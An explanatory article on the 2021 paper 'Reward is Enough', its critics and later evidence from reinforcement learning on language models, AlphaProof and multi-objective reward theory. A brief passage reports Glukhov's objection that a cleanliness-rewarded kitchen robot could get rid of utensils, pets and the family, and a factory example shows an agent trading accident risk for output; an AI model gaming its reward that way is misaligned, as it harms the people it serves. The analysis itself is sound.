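# "Reward is Enough" (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) and the debate it provoked

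## What the paper claims

*Reward is Enough* proposes that perception, language, planning and the other abilities associated with intelligence all serve the single purpose of maximising reward, a number that measures progress towards a goal. It also suggests that a machine that learns by trial and error to increase its reward could, in a rich enough environment, become an artificial general intelligence, a system with the broad and flexible competence of a human being.

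The journal *Artificial Intelligence* received the manuscript in November 2020 and put it online in May 2021. All four authors worked at DeepMind, the London-based AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Their shared field was reinforcement learning (RL), which studies how agents learn by trial and error to obtain more reward. Sutton is one of its founders and supervised the doctorates of both Silver and Precup. In 2017, DeepMind chose Sutton to lead its Edmonton lab with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. Precup ran the Montreal office, which Hassabis (2017) announced three months later in *Strengthening our commitment to Canadian research*. Silver had led the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional at the board game Go.

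### The reinforcement learning problem

The authors start from a definition by the computer scientist John McCarthy, for whom intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". RL turns that phrase into a formal problem with two interacting systems. The agent chooses actions. The environment is everything outside the agent, and it responds with observations. At each time step *t* the agent picks an action from its history, the full record of what it has observed and done so far:

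Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ

The environment then produces the next observation from that history, the latest action and possibly some randomness, η:

Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ)

The function α is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which RL researchers usually call its policy. Only the decision-maker counts as the agent, so a squirrel's environment includes its own eyes, legs and stomach as well as other squirrels.

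Reward is a special observation, a single number (a scalar) that the agent receives at every step. Stating a problem requires an environment with a reward signal and a rule for adding up the rewards. The agent maximises this cumulative reward, which might be the sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less, or the average per step. Silver and colleagues think a single number is flexible enough for most purposes. It can combine several objectives, weighted against each other, or it can come from a person who clicks a thumbs-up, which would cover goals nobody knows how to write down.

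The agent has limited memory and limited time. A lion may attack, for example, while an animal is still deciding whether to run. The paper uses these limits to explain why the agent has to learn. A person born in the Arctic needs to know about polar bears and building with ice, while one born in Africa needs to know about lions and building with mud. An agent with unlimited capacity could in principle start with the right knowledge for every possible life, but an agent with limited capacity has to learn what its own life requires.

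### Three claims that readers confuse

The reward hypothesis is Sutton's and is the oldest of the three. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces it to 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one scalar signal. This is a claim about whether numbers can express goals, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup, Singh and colleagues, 2021) formally studies when it holds.

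The main claim of "Reward is Enough" is the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which says that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ...". The hypothesis assumes that the goal is already a reward and concerns the abilities that come with pursuing it. Silver and colleagues say that these abilities should appear implicitly, in the service of some ordinary goal such as finding food. They distinguish this from the much weaker claim that an agent can acquire perception and language if it is rewarded for each object it names correctly and each grammatical sentence it produces.

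"Reward is Enough" also makes a conjecture about learning, that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will "in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence".

Some of the claims could be true while others are false. If no single number can capture how a person weighs justice against mercy, the reward hypothesis is false, but hunger might still explain everything a squirrel can do. If reward does explain every ability, but learning those abilities from scratch would take a million years of experience, the reward-is-enough hypothesis is true and the conjecture is false.

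Sutton made a similar distinction a few months after publication in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. Hanson asked why the paper had so little on how agents build internal models of the world, and Sutton replied, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." That is more modest than the paper's abstract, which says that powerful RL agents "could constitute a solution to artificial general intelligence". Much of the disagreement over the title comes from this difference. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of course slides, treats the paper as a thought experiment and proposes "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better name.

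### The argument, step by step

The authors do not number their premises, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Rich environments demand many abilities. An agent that cannot perceive, remember or plan will collect less reward in them than one that can.
2. Whatever maximises reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.
3. Many different rewards would demand similar abilities, so not much hangs on picking exactly the right one.
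4. Learning by trial and error is the most general and scalable way to maximise reward.

Two examples carry the case. The first is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or negative hunger. The other is an imaginary kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, as judged by a person who inspects the kitchen now and then. The authors list what each would need:

| Ability | Squirrel | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
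| Perception | identify good nuts | tell clean utensils from dirty ones |
| Knowledge | understand nuts | understand utensils |
| Motor control | collect nuts | manipulate utensils |
| Memory | recall where the nuts are | recall where the utensils are |
| Planning | choose where to hide nuts | not listed |
| Language | not listed | predict future mess from conversation |
| Social intelligence | bluff about hiding places to prevent theft | encourage young children to make less mess |

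In both cases the reward is simple and the difficulty comes from the environment. A squirrel handling a nut has to cope with its own muscles and joints, with leaves, branches and soil, with nuts of different shapes, with wind and snow, and later with injury or old age. The robot has to handle utensils that are under glare, half hidden in clutter, damaged or caked with food.

"Reward is Enough" argues that different rewards can call for the same abilities. A squirrel would have to see, move and handle things whether it maximised survival time or reproductive success, or minimised pain. So would a robot whose reward was its users' approval or the healthiness of their meals. The paper suggests that even the goal of collecting round pebbles, with a reward of +1 for each, would call for a wide range of skills.

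"Reward is Enough" accepts that some knowledge has to be present at birth. A newborn gazelle, for example, may need to flee a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Evolution supplies such knowledge in animals, and designers supply it in machines. But nobody can program a response to every situation in advance, and the longer and more varied an agent's life, the more it must learn for itself.

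It is close to true by definition that an agent that maximises reward will have the abilities its environment demands. If memory always brings in more reward, an agent without memory is not maximising reward. But real agents only do more or less well, and "Reward is Enough" asks only for an agent that "performs well". Such an agent can still lack an ability that the best possible agent would have. A robot might keep a kitchen acceptably clean without understanding any of the conversation in it. The argument therefore depends on how severe the environment's demands are, and "Reward is Enough" says only that the robot must "presumably" have language and the squirrel must "presumably" plan.

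"Reward is Enough" aims partly to give a better kind of explanation for intelligent abilities. AI researchers have usually given each ability its own problem, such as labelling objects in photographs or parsing sentences. Telling crocodiles from logs is a problem of this sort, but the problem as posed leaves out why anyone would want to tell them apart. An animal does so to avoid being eaten, which also determines how serious a mistake is, since misjudging a crocodile is worse for a swimmer than for a walker. Abilities that developed together in pursuit of a single goal would also not need to be fitted together afterwards.

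### Two harder cases: language and general intelligence

"Reward is Enough" concedes that language looks like a poor fit for its hypothesis, since the big advances of the time came from predicting text. Training a model to predict the words in a large body of writing had brought progress all at once on grammar, word meaning, summarising and dialogue, which researchers had previously worked on separately. But Silver and colleagues doubt whether prediction can produce the rest of what people do with language. People talk while carrying an awkward object together, and use gestures and tone of voice. They also talk to achieve goals, as when a salesperson adapts their language to sell more or a politician to win votes. Miners need words about the stability of rock, and farmers about soil. People must also sometimes find language for a situation that no existing text covers, such as a new disease.

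"Reward is Enough" instead treats an utterance as an action like any other, because sentences influence the other agents in the environment. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog gets an object without walking over to it. The examples build up to instructions for growing food and negotiations over who eats it, with each step rewarding greater linguistic skill. This plausibly explains why language is worth having, but it does not show that an agent starting with no language would acquire these skills by trial and error, or that prediction could not produce them too. Language models have since become the main test of this part of the paper.

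Researchers usually measure an agent's general intelligence across a collection of environments and goals. Silver and colleagues instead consider one reward in one complex environment, because they argue that a single life already contains that variety. An animal pursuing food or offspring has to forage, fight and flee at different times, though no one labels these as separate tasks. An artificial agent with a goal as simple as keeping its battery charged would need an equally wide range of subgoals if its experience were rich enough. They conclude that maximising reward "should therefore be enough to yield an artificial general intelligence".

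The paper's claim depends heavily on what counts as a "rich enough" environment. The natural world surely qualifies. According to the McGill University slides, some simulated worlds might too, but most of the environments RL researchers use definitely do not.

### Why not something else?

"Reward is Enough" also considers whether something other than reward could be enough, and raises different kinds of objections to the alternatives.

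"Reward is Enough" argues that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing an action. A perfect forecast of tomorrow's weather, for example, is not enough to decide whether to go sailing. The same holds for unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. The paper objects to prediction "in isolation" but accepts that a reward maximiser may learn to predict its observations and use the predictions to plan. A system could therefore get most of its competence from prediction and only its direction from reward, and still fit the paper's description.

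A system trained by supervised learning on human examples learns to act by copying people. Silver and colleagues doubt that copying can serve non-human goals in non-human environments, or lead to solutions that no human has shown. They also argue that a fixed data set, whatever its origin, may lack the behaviour a task requires. A large record of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. An agent that keeps interacting with its environment can try things absent from the record, find out where its knowledge is wrong and correct the most pressing errors first.

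Evolution did produce intelligence, and "Reward is Enough" fits it into its framework by treating reproductive success as one possible reward, and mutation and selection as one way of maximising it. The paper suggests that evolution may explain the brain a baby starts with, while trial-and-error learning from an internal reward may explain how it becomes an adult's. Machines can have other goals and use other methods. Silver and his colleagues argue that the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that brains minimise surprise fails because it cannot be applied to an arbitrary goal, such as checkmating an opponent.

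### The evidence the authors offer

"Reward is Enough" contains no new experiment and no proof. Silver and his co-authors state that they offer no theoretical guarantee on sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs to learn something. That amount depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions designers build in, and one can construct environments in which learning fails altogether. For support, the paper relies on a handful of earlier systems.

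"Reward is Enough" uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games, as its main example. Earlier researchers had used separate techniques for openings, shape, tactics and endgames in Go, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero was trained for one goal, to win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. A neural network takes a position as input, gives each possible move a probability and estimates the final result. A search procedure uses both outputs to explore continuations and choose a move. When the game ends, the program receives −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then shifts the network's estimates towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured.

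The chess version of AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against it. It also rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings although nobody had rewarded it for openings, which is a small-scale example of the pattern the hypothesis predicts. But the four hours relied on 5,000 specialised processors playing games, in a world with fixed rules where losing a game does no harm. The team also trained a separate copy for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, so the learning method was general but no single trained system played all three.

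The other examples come from video games and robotics. Agents that maximise their score in Atari games have learned aspects of object recognition, navigation and motor control, depending on the game. The robotics example is the closest to the squirrel with a nut. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had seven robot arms practise picking up objects. The reward was 1 if the gripper held something above a certain height at the end and 0 if not, with a small penalty for each step. The system succeeded on 96% of attempts with objects that were new to it. It also learned to probe objects, push them into better positions and try again after a bad grip, none of which earned reward directly. Learning this one skill took more than 580,000 attempts over several weeks.

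Silver and colleagues call all this "some practical evidence" and admit that the settings are far narrower than anything an animal faces. They also address the worry that one number per step is too little to learn from. They answer that the agent can also watch others, learn to predict its observations, and learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. In chess, as Sutton explained to Hanson in the AIhub interview, the reward is zero until the game is over, but the value function rises and falls with every move, so the player can use it to judge how the game is going. They leave to future research whether such aids make learning fast enough in a world as complicated as the real one. They note that other researchers have simplified the problem to make it tractable, but they prefer to "accept the challenge head-on".

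## Whether maximising reward explains and produces intelligence

Maximising reward could be enough to explain the intelligence that already exists, or enough to build more of it. The squirrel example is about explaining intelligence, and the AlphaZero example is about building it. Most early critics disputed the explanation. Evidence about whether reward can build intelligence came later, much of it from language models, although Silver and his co-authors had doubted that predicting text could produce the full range of human language.

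### Evolution or a single lifetime

For an animal, "reward" can mean reproductive fitness, which natural selection increases over many generations, or a brain signal, involving dopamine, that trains the animal during its lifetime. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the claim in "Reward is Enough" is trivial if reward means fitness, since evolution did produce creatures that see and talk. If reward means a single training signal in the brain, he argues, the claim is mostly false, because brains also learn by prediction and from other signals, and genes fix some of their circuits in advance.

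Byrnes asks the reader to design the brain of a bird that has to learn to sing, given a circuit that already scores each song. To learn which notes to sing, the bird needs more reward for better singing. But it must also divide its time between practising and looking for food, and a bad singer needs more practice than a good one, so practice should become more rewarding as the song gets worse. Rewarding improvement instead of quality doesn't help, because a bird that improves slowly would find practice dull when it ought to keep going. Birds' brains solve the problem with two signals. The area that controls the notes gets more reward when the song sounds good, and the area that decides whether to practise gets more when it sounds bad.

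In principle, a single reward could still teach the bird to sing. An agent that maximises cumulative reward should accept singing badly now in order to sing well later, much as a chess player sacrifices a pawn for a later advantage. But the bird would have to discover within one lifetime that practice brings reward long afterwards. The case shows why evolution would add a second signal, but it doesn't show that one signal could never work.

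The other case concerns perception. Imagine a brain in which every part follows the same rule, which is to change whatever led up to a bad event. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes him less keen on camping there again, as intended, but also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. Byrnes calls this wishful thinking. Failing to recognise a real spider might eventually hurt Ned, but the bad signal here comes from his brain's own recognition of the threat, so failing to recognise it stops the signal at once. Byrnes concludes that a brain has to keep its main reward signal away from much of its perception, and points out that low-level sensory processing does seem to learn purely by prediction.

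Byrnes anticipates the likely reply that a system with all these parts is still RL, just a more sophisticated kind. The 2021 paper leaves room for this, since Silver and colleagues let the agent learn from signals besides reward. A footnote adds that the agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal as long as it serves that goal. Byrnes does not object to this version, but did not get the impression from the paper's text or title that this was what it meant. The reply preserves the hypothesis but weakens it, because something other than reward then explains much of how the agent learns, even if reward explains what all the learning is for.

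### Whether the explanation is circular

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that achievement by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. Roitblat compares this to the student in Molière's play who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton came close to conceding the point when he said in the AIhub interview with Hanson that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

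Still, the hypothesis goes beyond the definition. It implies that ordinary goals such as finding food require perception, memory, language and other abilities. That could turn out to be false, and some abilities might be by-products. Roitblat borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who described the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. The spaces exist because arches leave gaps, though a visitor might think the architect wanted somewhere to put the decoration. It is easy to make up a story in which any given ability earns some reward, so such a story doesn't prove that the ability arose for that reason.

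Hanson gave Sutton a case of this kind from the 1970s, when researchers put a bowl of free food in the cages of animals that had learned to press a lever for their meals. The animals ignored the bowl and kept pressing the lever. They ate from the bowl only when the lever was locked, and soon went back to check the lever. Sutton answered that "we don't know what our rewards are", and that they probably include understanding the world for its own sake. He may well be right, but if the reward can be anything, almost any behaviour will fit the hypothesis, and it predicts little about an animal until someone can measure the animal's reward independently. This problem is much smaller for machines because their designers choose the reward.

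Roitblat also sees the paper as a return to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments. Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, develops the comparison in *Reward is not enough* (2022). He matches the behaviourist's stimuli to states, responses to actions and reinforcement to reward. Silver and colleagues had tried to pre-empt the comparison by noting that an RL agent, unlike the creatures of behaviourist theory, can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even B. F. Skinner, the most radical of the behaviourists, never denied internal states and only thought that a creature's history mattered more.

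Sutton's answer to Hanson was stronger than the one in the paper. He said that behaviourists refused to talk about what goes on inside the mind, whereas RL researchers spend their time on it. He drew on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a brain computes, and why, from which algorithm it uses and how its cells carry it out. For Sutton, reward belongs to the "what" and "why", and it gives the agent a reason to build a model of the world: "You need a model in order to get a reward." This is a good defence of the field, but it helps the paper less, because "Reward is Enough" deliberately leaves out the inside of the agent.

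Glukhov also traces the paper's idea to economic man, the imaginary person who always pursues the most wealth. Typical innovators can expect to gain little or nothing, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit, yet people go on innovating. Others turn to crime although honest work would pay them more over a lifetime. The crime example is weak, because Silver and colleagues are writing about agents with limited knowledge and time, which can misjudge which choice would earn them more. The innovators are harder to explain. Adding a sense of "calling" to their reward makes the theory fit their behaviour, but only after the fact.

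Glukhov objects more directly that the kitchen robot could get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family instead of developing language and social skills. Even perfect reward maximisation would then not guarantee the listed abilities unless a person had first ruled out such shortcuts.

### Testing the conjecture

The conjecture that powerful RL agents will in practice become intelligent is easier to test. Developers now train the leading language models in two stages. The first is self-supervised learning, which produces a base model by training a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of human text. The second is RL. For mathematics and programming, developers mostly use verifiable rewards, which the model earns when a program checks its answer and finds it correct. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant way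 to train reasoning models after pretraining.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran a fairly pure version of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of the model presented in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team applied RL directly to a base model without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, and right answers receive 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.

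Trained this way, models began to reflect on their own reasoning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that nobody had programmed this behaviour in. "Reward is Enough" predicts this pattern, in which a simple reward produces an ability that nobody specified. But the base model had 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also learned from curated examples.

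Pretraining matters so much partly because a model that never gets an answer right never receives a reward. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially sparse when a domain is new to the model. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing at least one right answer. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, the group's chance falls to about one in 60,000, and when every answer in a group fails, there is nothing to reinforce. In 2021, "Reward is Enough" gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Pretraining on human text has since turned out to avoid much of that problem.

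AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, is closer to what Silver and his co-authors had in mind. Silver and Sutton use it as a leading example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, and that its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated 100 million more.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns to prove theorems. Its environment is Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agent proposes a step, and Lean carries it out and shows what remains to be proved. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step, so shorter proofs score higher. As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides a search. For the hardest problems, the system first practises on variants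 it generates, such as simpler or more general versions.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem of the competition. Together with a separate geometry program, it matched the score of a silver medallist, though it took far longer than the human contestants.

The figures in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* omit what AlphaProof's network learned before RL. It had first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate human provers from about 300,000 individual proof steps. Its practice problems also drew on human work, since a language model had produced some 80 million formal statements by translating about a million problems written by people. RL still improved the system a great deal. Over the equivalent of 4,000 specialised processors running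 for 20 days, it solved more and more problems, including competition problems that it had not trained on. But Hubert and colleagues measure this progress from a network that could already imitate human proofs. They therefore show how much reward can add to human knowledge, but leave open how far reward alone would get.

### Whether reward adds abilities or only selects them

Roitblat argued in 2021 that reward can choose among the actions available to an agent but cannot create new ones. For example, a mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly like a bat. Glukhov made the same point by distinguishing optimising from inventing, and thought that no agent trained on a single reward could invent something like block codes, which protect stored data by adding a short summary to each block. That claim looks weaker now, since systems related to AlphaZero have discovered better algorithms for sorting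 and for multiplying matrices, according to Hubert and colleagues.

Roitblat's version reappeared in 2025 in a dispute about language models. Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RL-trained counterparts, counting a problem as solved if any one of *k* attempts was right. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up when given many. On this view, RL makes a model produce more reliably what it could already produce occasionally, and reduces the variety of its output.

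*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view, that RL builds new abilities by perfecting simple steps until the model can chain many of them together. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time would solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it would succeed about 35% of the time. Whether that counts as a new ability or an old one made reliable is partly a matter of definition.

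Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined token by token where the gain from RL arises. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, with a copy they had trained with RL. Their main test was 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They ran the two models side by side and let the base model write, but inserted the RL model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens (about 4% of positions). They also tried simpler interventions, such as making the base model start with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word.

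| Who wrote the answer | Right on a single attempt | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the RL model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 100% |

The base model wrote 96% of the successful mixture, so most of the mathematics in it came from pretraining. But the other 4% came from RL, and using the base model's top choices at those points gave much worse results. The 4% figure also understates RL's effect, because every inserted word changes what comes after it. The mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model only 61.4%, which fits the view that RL reduces the variety of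 a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models, and only on mathematics, so the proportions could differ elsewhere.

Pretraining and RL together nearly doubled the score here, and in AlphaProof they produced medal-level proofs. Neither result shows how much reward could have done alone, because in both cases RL began with a network that already contained human knowledge. Supporters of the 2021 paper can count these systems as successes, and so can people who attribute most of their ability to prediction. Separating the two views would require an agent that learned language or mathematics from reward, without the human text. AlphaZero learned in a similar way, but only to play board games.

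### The authors' next attempt

Silver and Sutton give human data more credit in 2025 than "Reward is Enough" did in 2021. They write that language models have achieved "a sweeping level of generality", and that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently. They also admit that the game-playing agents never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended reality.

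Silver and Sutton argue that learning from people limits what an AI can achieve. They say the best human data will soon run out, and that it cannot contain theorems or technologies nobody has thought of yet. Human judges also impose a limit, because an agent gets no reward for a good idea that they fail to appreciate. In their example, an AI that learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think a machine would have to do the same. So they want agents that act over months or years and are rewarded for measured results, such as a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material.

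This is a good argument for adding experience to human data, but it gives no reason to leave the human data out. Silver and Sutton also restate the old hypothesis more cautiously, writing that a single reward signal "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence" if an agent optimises it very effectively. A footnote adds that the environment may include people and that the reward may come from their feedback. That makes the hypothesis more plausible and harder to refute, since it now covers much of how companies already train language models.

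Both men have since founded companies. Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup that aims to reach superintelligence through RL. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Four of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run RL at the company. He led the RL work on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

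Sutton founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, and they described their plans in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their main complaint about language models is that the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, stop changing once people start using it. The world is too large for anyone to prepare a model for all of it, so an agent has to keep learning wherever it is. But training a network on one new example can erase much of what it learned before. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, so that most of them barely change, and continually adding new units with random weights for the training to try out. The long-term target is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current hardware but could be feasible in five to ten years.

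Sutton also said that success in mathematics leaves a problem unsolved. In Go, a program can work out the result of each move from the rules, and in mathematics it can use Lean to do this. In the real world, an agent has to learn a model of what its actions will do and then plan with it, and Sutton said there were no examples of this yet. Javed narrowed the claim to agents that also discover their own abstractions. Both would let an agent start with prior learning. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards, and Sutton expects people to copy robots that have already learned and let the copies continue learning.

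## Whether a single number can express every goal

Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal still has the agent maximise a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) objects to this part of the theory. It accepts maximising reward but argues that the reward should be a vector, a list of numbers with one for each objective. It gives technical, biological and safety arguments for this.

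Silver and colleagues use "reward" to mean a single number, even where there are several objectives to weigh against each other, although the wording of the reward-is-enough hypothesis doesn't specify this. They count multi-objective learning among the specialised problems, and argue that a solution to the general problem will cover the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues think the single number is the special case, because it is a list of length one. An agent built for lists can therefore handle a single number, but combining a list into one number loses information.

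The critics agree that one number is enough for an agent to gain knowledge, learn and imitate others. They also accept that it is enough for basic language, because reward-maximising agents have developed simple languages in experiments. They doubt that it is enough for the way people use language, since someone who wants to persuade a colleague may also want to keep the colleague's trust. This example is rather weak, because an agent that maximises cumulative reward already has a reason to protect trust that will bring it reward later. The critics see similar conflicts in perception, where looking more carefully takes more effort, and in social life, where agents with different needs have to compromise.

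An agent with a list of objectives still needs a rule for choosing between, say, more speed and more safety. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that designers can reduce the list to one number if they know how a particular user combines the objectives. The technical dispute is about which rules allow this reduction.

### Weighted sums

The obvious way to combine several objectives into one number is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results. Suppose an animal can spend its day foraging, which brings 10 units of food and no water, or at the river, which brings 10 units of water and no food. If it splits the day, it loses time walking and gets 4 units of each.

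| Day | Food | Water | Equal weights (0.5 and 0.5) | Food matters more (0.75 and 0.25) | Smaller of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| River | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No weighting selects the split day. If food has weight *w* and water has weight 1 − *w*, foraging scores 10*w*, the river scores 10(1 − *w*) and the split day always scores 4. One of the two weights must be at least 0.5, so either foraging or the river scores at least 5. Yet the split day is a reasonable choice, since neither alternative is better for both food and water. Vamplew and colleagues point out that weighting can exclude whole regions of sensible compromises in this way.

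However, an animal that tosses a coin each morning to choose between foraging and going to the river averages 5 units each of food and water, which is more of both than it gets by splitting the day. So the example matters only if the agent has to follow a fixed policy with no element of chance, or if it needs both every day, as a real animal in a desert might.

A different reward would also solve the problem. The agent could receive the smaller of its two totals at the end of the day, as in the last column. This reward is still a single number, but it depends on everything the agent has gathered that day, so the agent has to keep track of both totals. An agent can normally act without rewards once its training is over, but one that relies on running totals has to keep receiving them, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026)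 states in its title. Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right about weighted sums, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

### Strict priorities

Their other technical example, strict priority (or lexicographic ordering), is harder to get around. The less important objective only breaks ties, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match.

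The owners of a factory whose daily output ranges from 0 to 100 might consider any accident worse than any loss of output. No fixed penalty per accident fully captures this preference, because some risk of an accident will always be small enough for the agent to accept in exchange for more output. With a penalty of 101, a day with full output and one accident scores −1, which is correctly worse than a day with no output and no accident. But if the agent can gain 2 points of output by accepting a 1% risk of an accident, the expected penalty is only 1.01, so it takes the risk, while an agent that put safety strictly first would refuse. With a penalty of 10,000, the agent refuses a 1% risk but still accepts a risk of one in 10,000 for the same 2 points.

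Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that a preference of this kind needs a reward with two parts. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe, and considers everything else only if the probabilities are equal. In one example, an agent must reach a target on the far side of a danger zone. It takes a short cut through part of the zone if risk is only penalised, but goes all the way round if safety has strict priority.

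They also acknowledge that such cases may be uncommon, and that a scalar may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, if every factory decision that affects the accident risk changes it by at least 1%, any penalty above 10,000 would outweigh the entire output. People may also not want a strict priority very often. A car that put safety strictly first would stay parked if that were even slightly safer than driving.

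Turning priorities into one number can also go wrong in practice. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that trains a model to generate scientific ideas, which are scored on five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward counts only the primary criteria. Otherwise it counts all nine, to give the model more to learn from early in training. At one point per criterion, an idea that meets all five primary criteria scores 5, but one that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary ones scores 7.

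### When a scalar reward exists

Bowling and colleagues ask exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history happens. They prove that a Markov reward, one that depends only on the agent's latest experience, can reproduce these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

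| Condition | In plain words | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy, if nobody can compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | If an apple is better than a banana, a coin toss for an apple or chocolate is better than one for a banana or chocolate | A limit on average risk |
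| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst prospect is exactly as good as the one in the middle | Strict priority |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two futures only scales the strength of the preference between them, by a discount factor | Doing a different thing in each of two rooms |

The factory shows why strict priority breaks continuity. Full output without an accident is best, no output without an accident comes second, and an accident is worst. Continuity requires that some gamble between full output and an accident be exactly as good as no output. No such gamble exists, because any chance of an accident, however small, makes the gamble worse than no output, and with no chance at all it is better.

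The first four conditions are the classic ones that von Neumann and Morgenstern used for expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. They are enough on their own if the reward may depend on the whole history. Each new experience then earns a reward equal to the amount by which it raises the value of the history so far. The drawback is that computing this reward may take a complete memory of the past. The fifth condition removes the need for that memory. It lets one split the value *u* of a history into the reward *r* for its first experience *t* and the discounted value of the rest, *h*:

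u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

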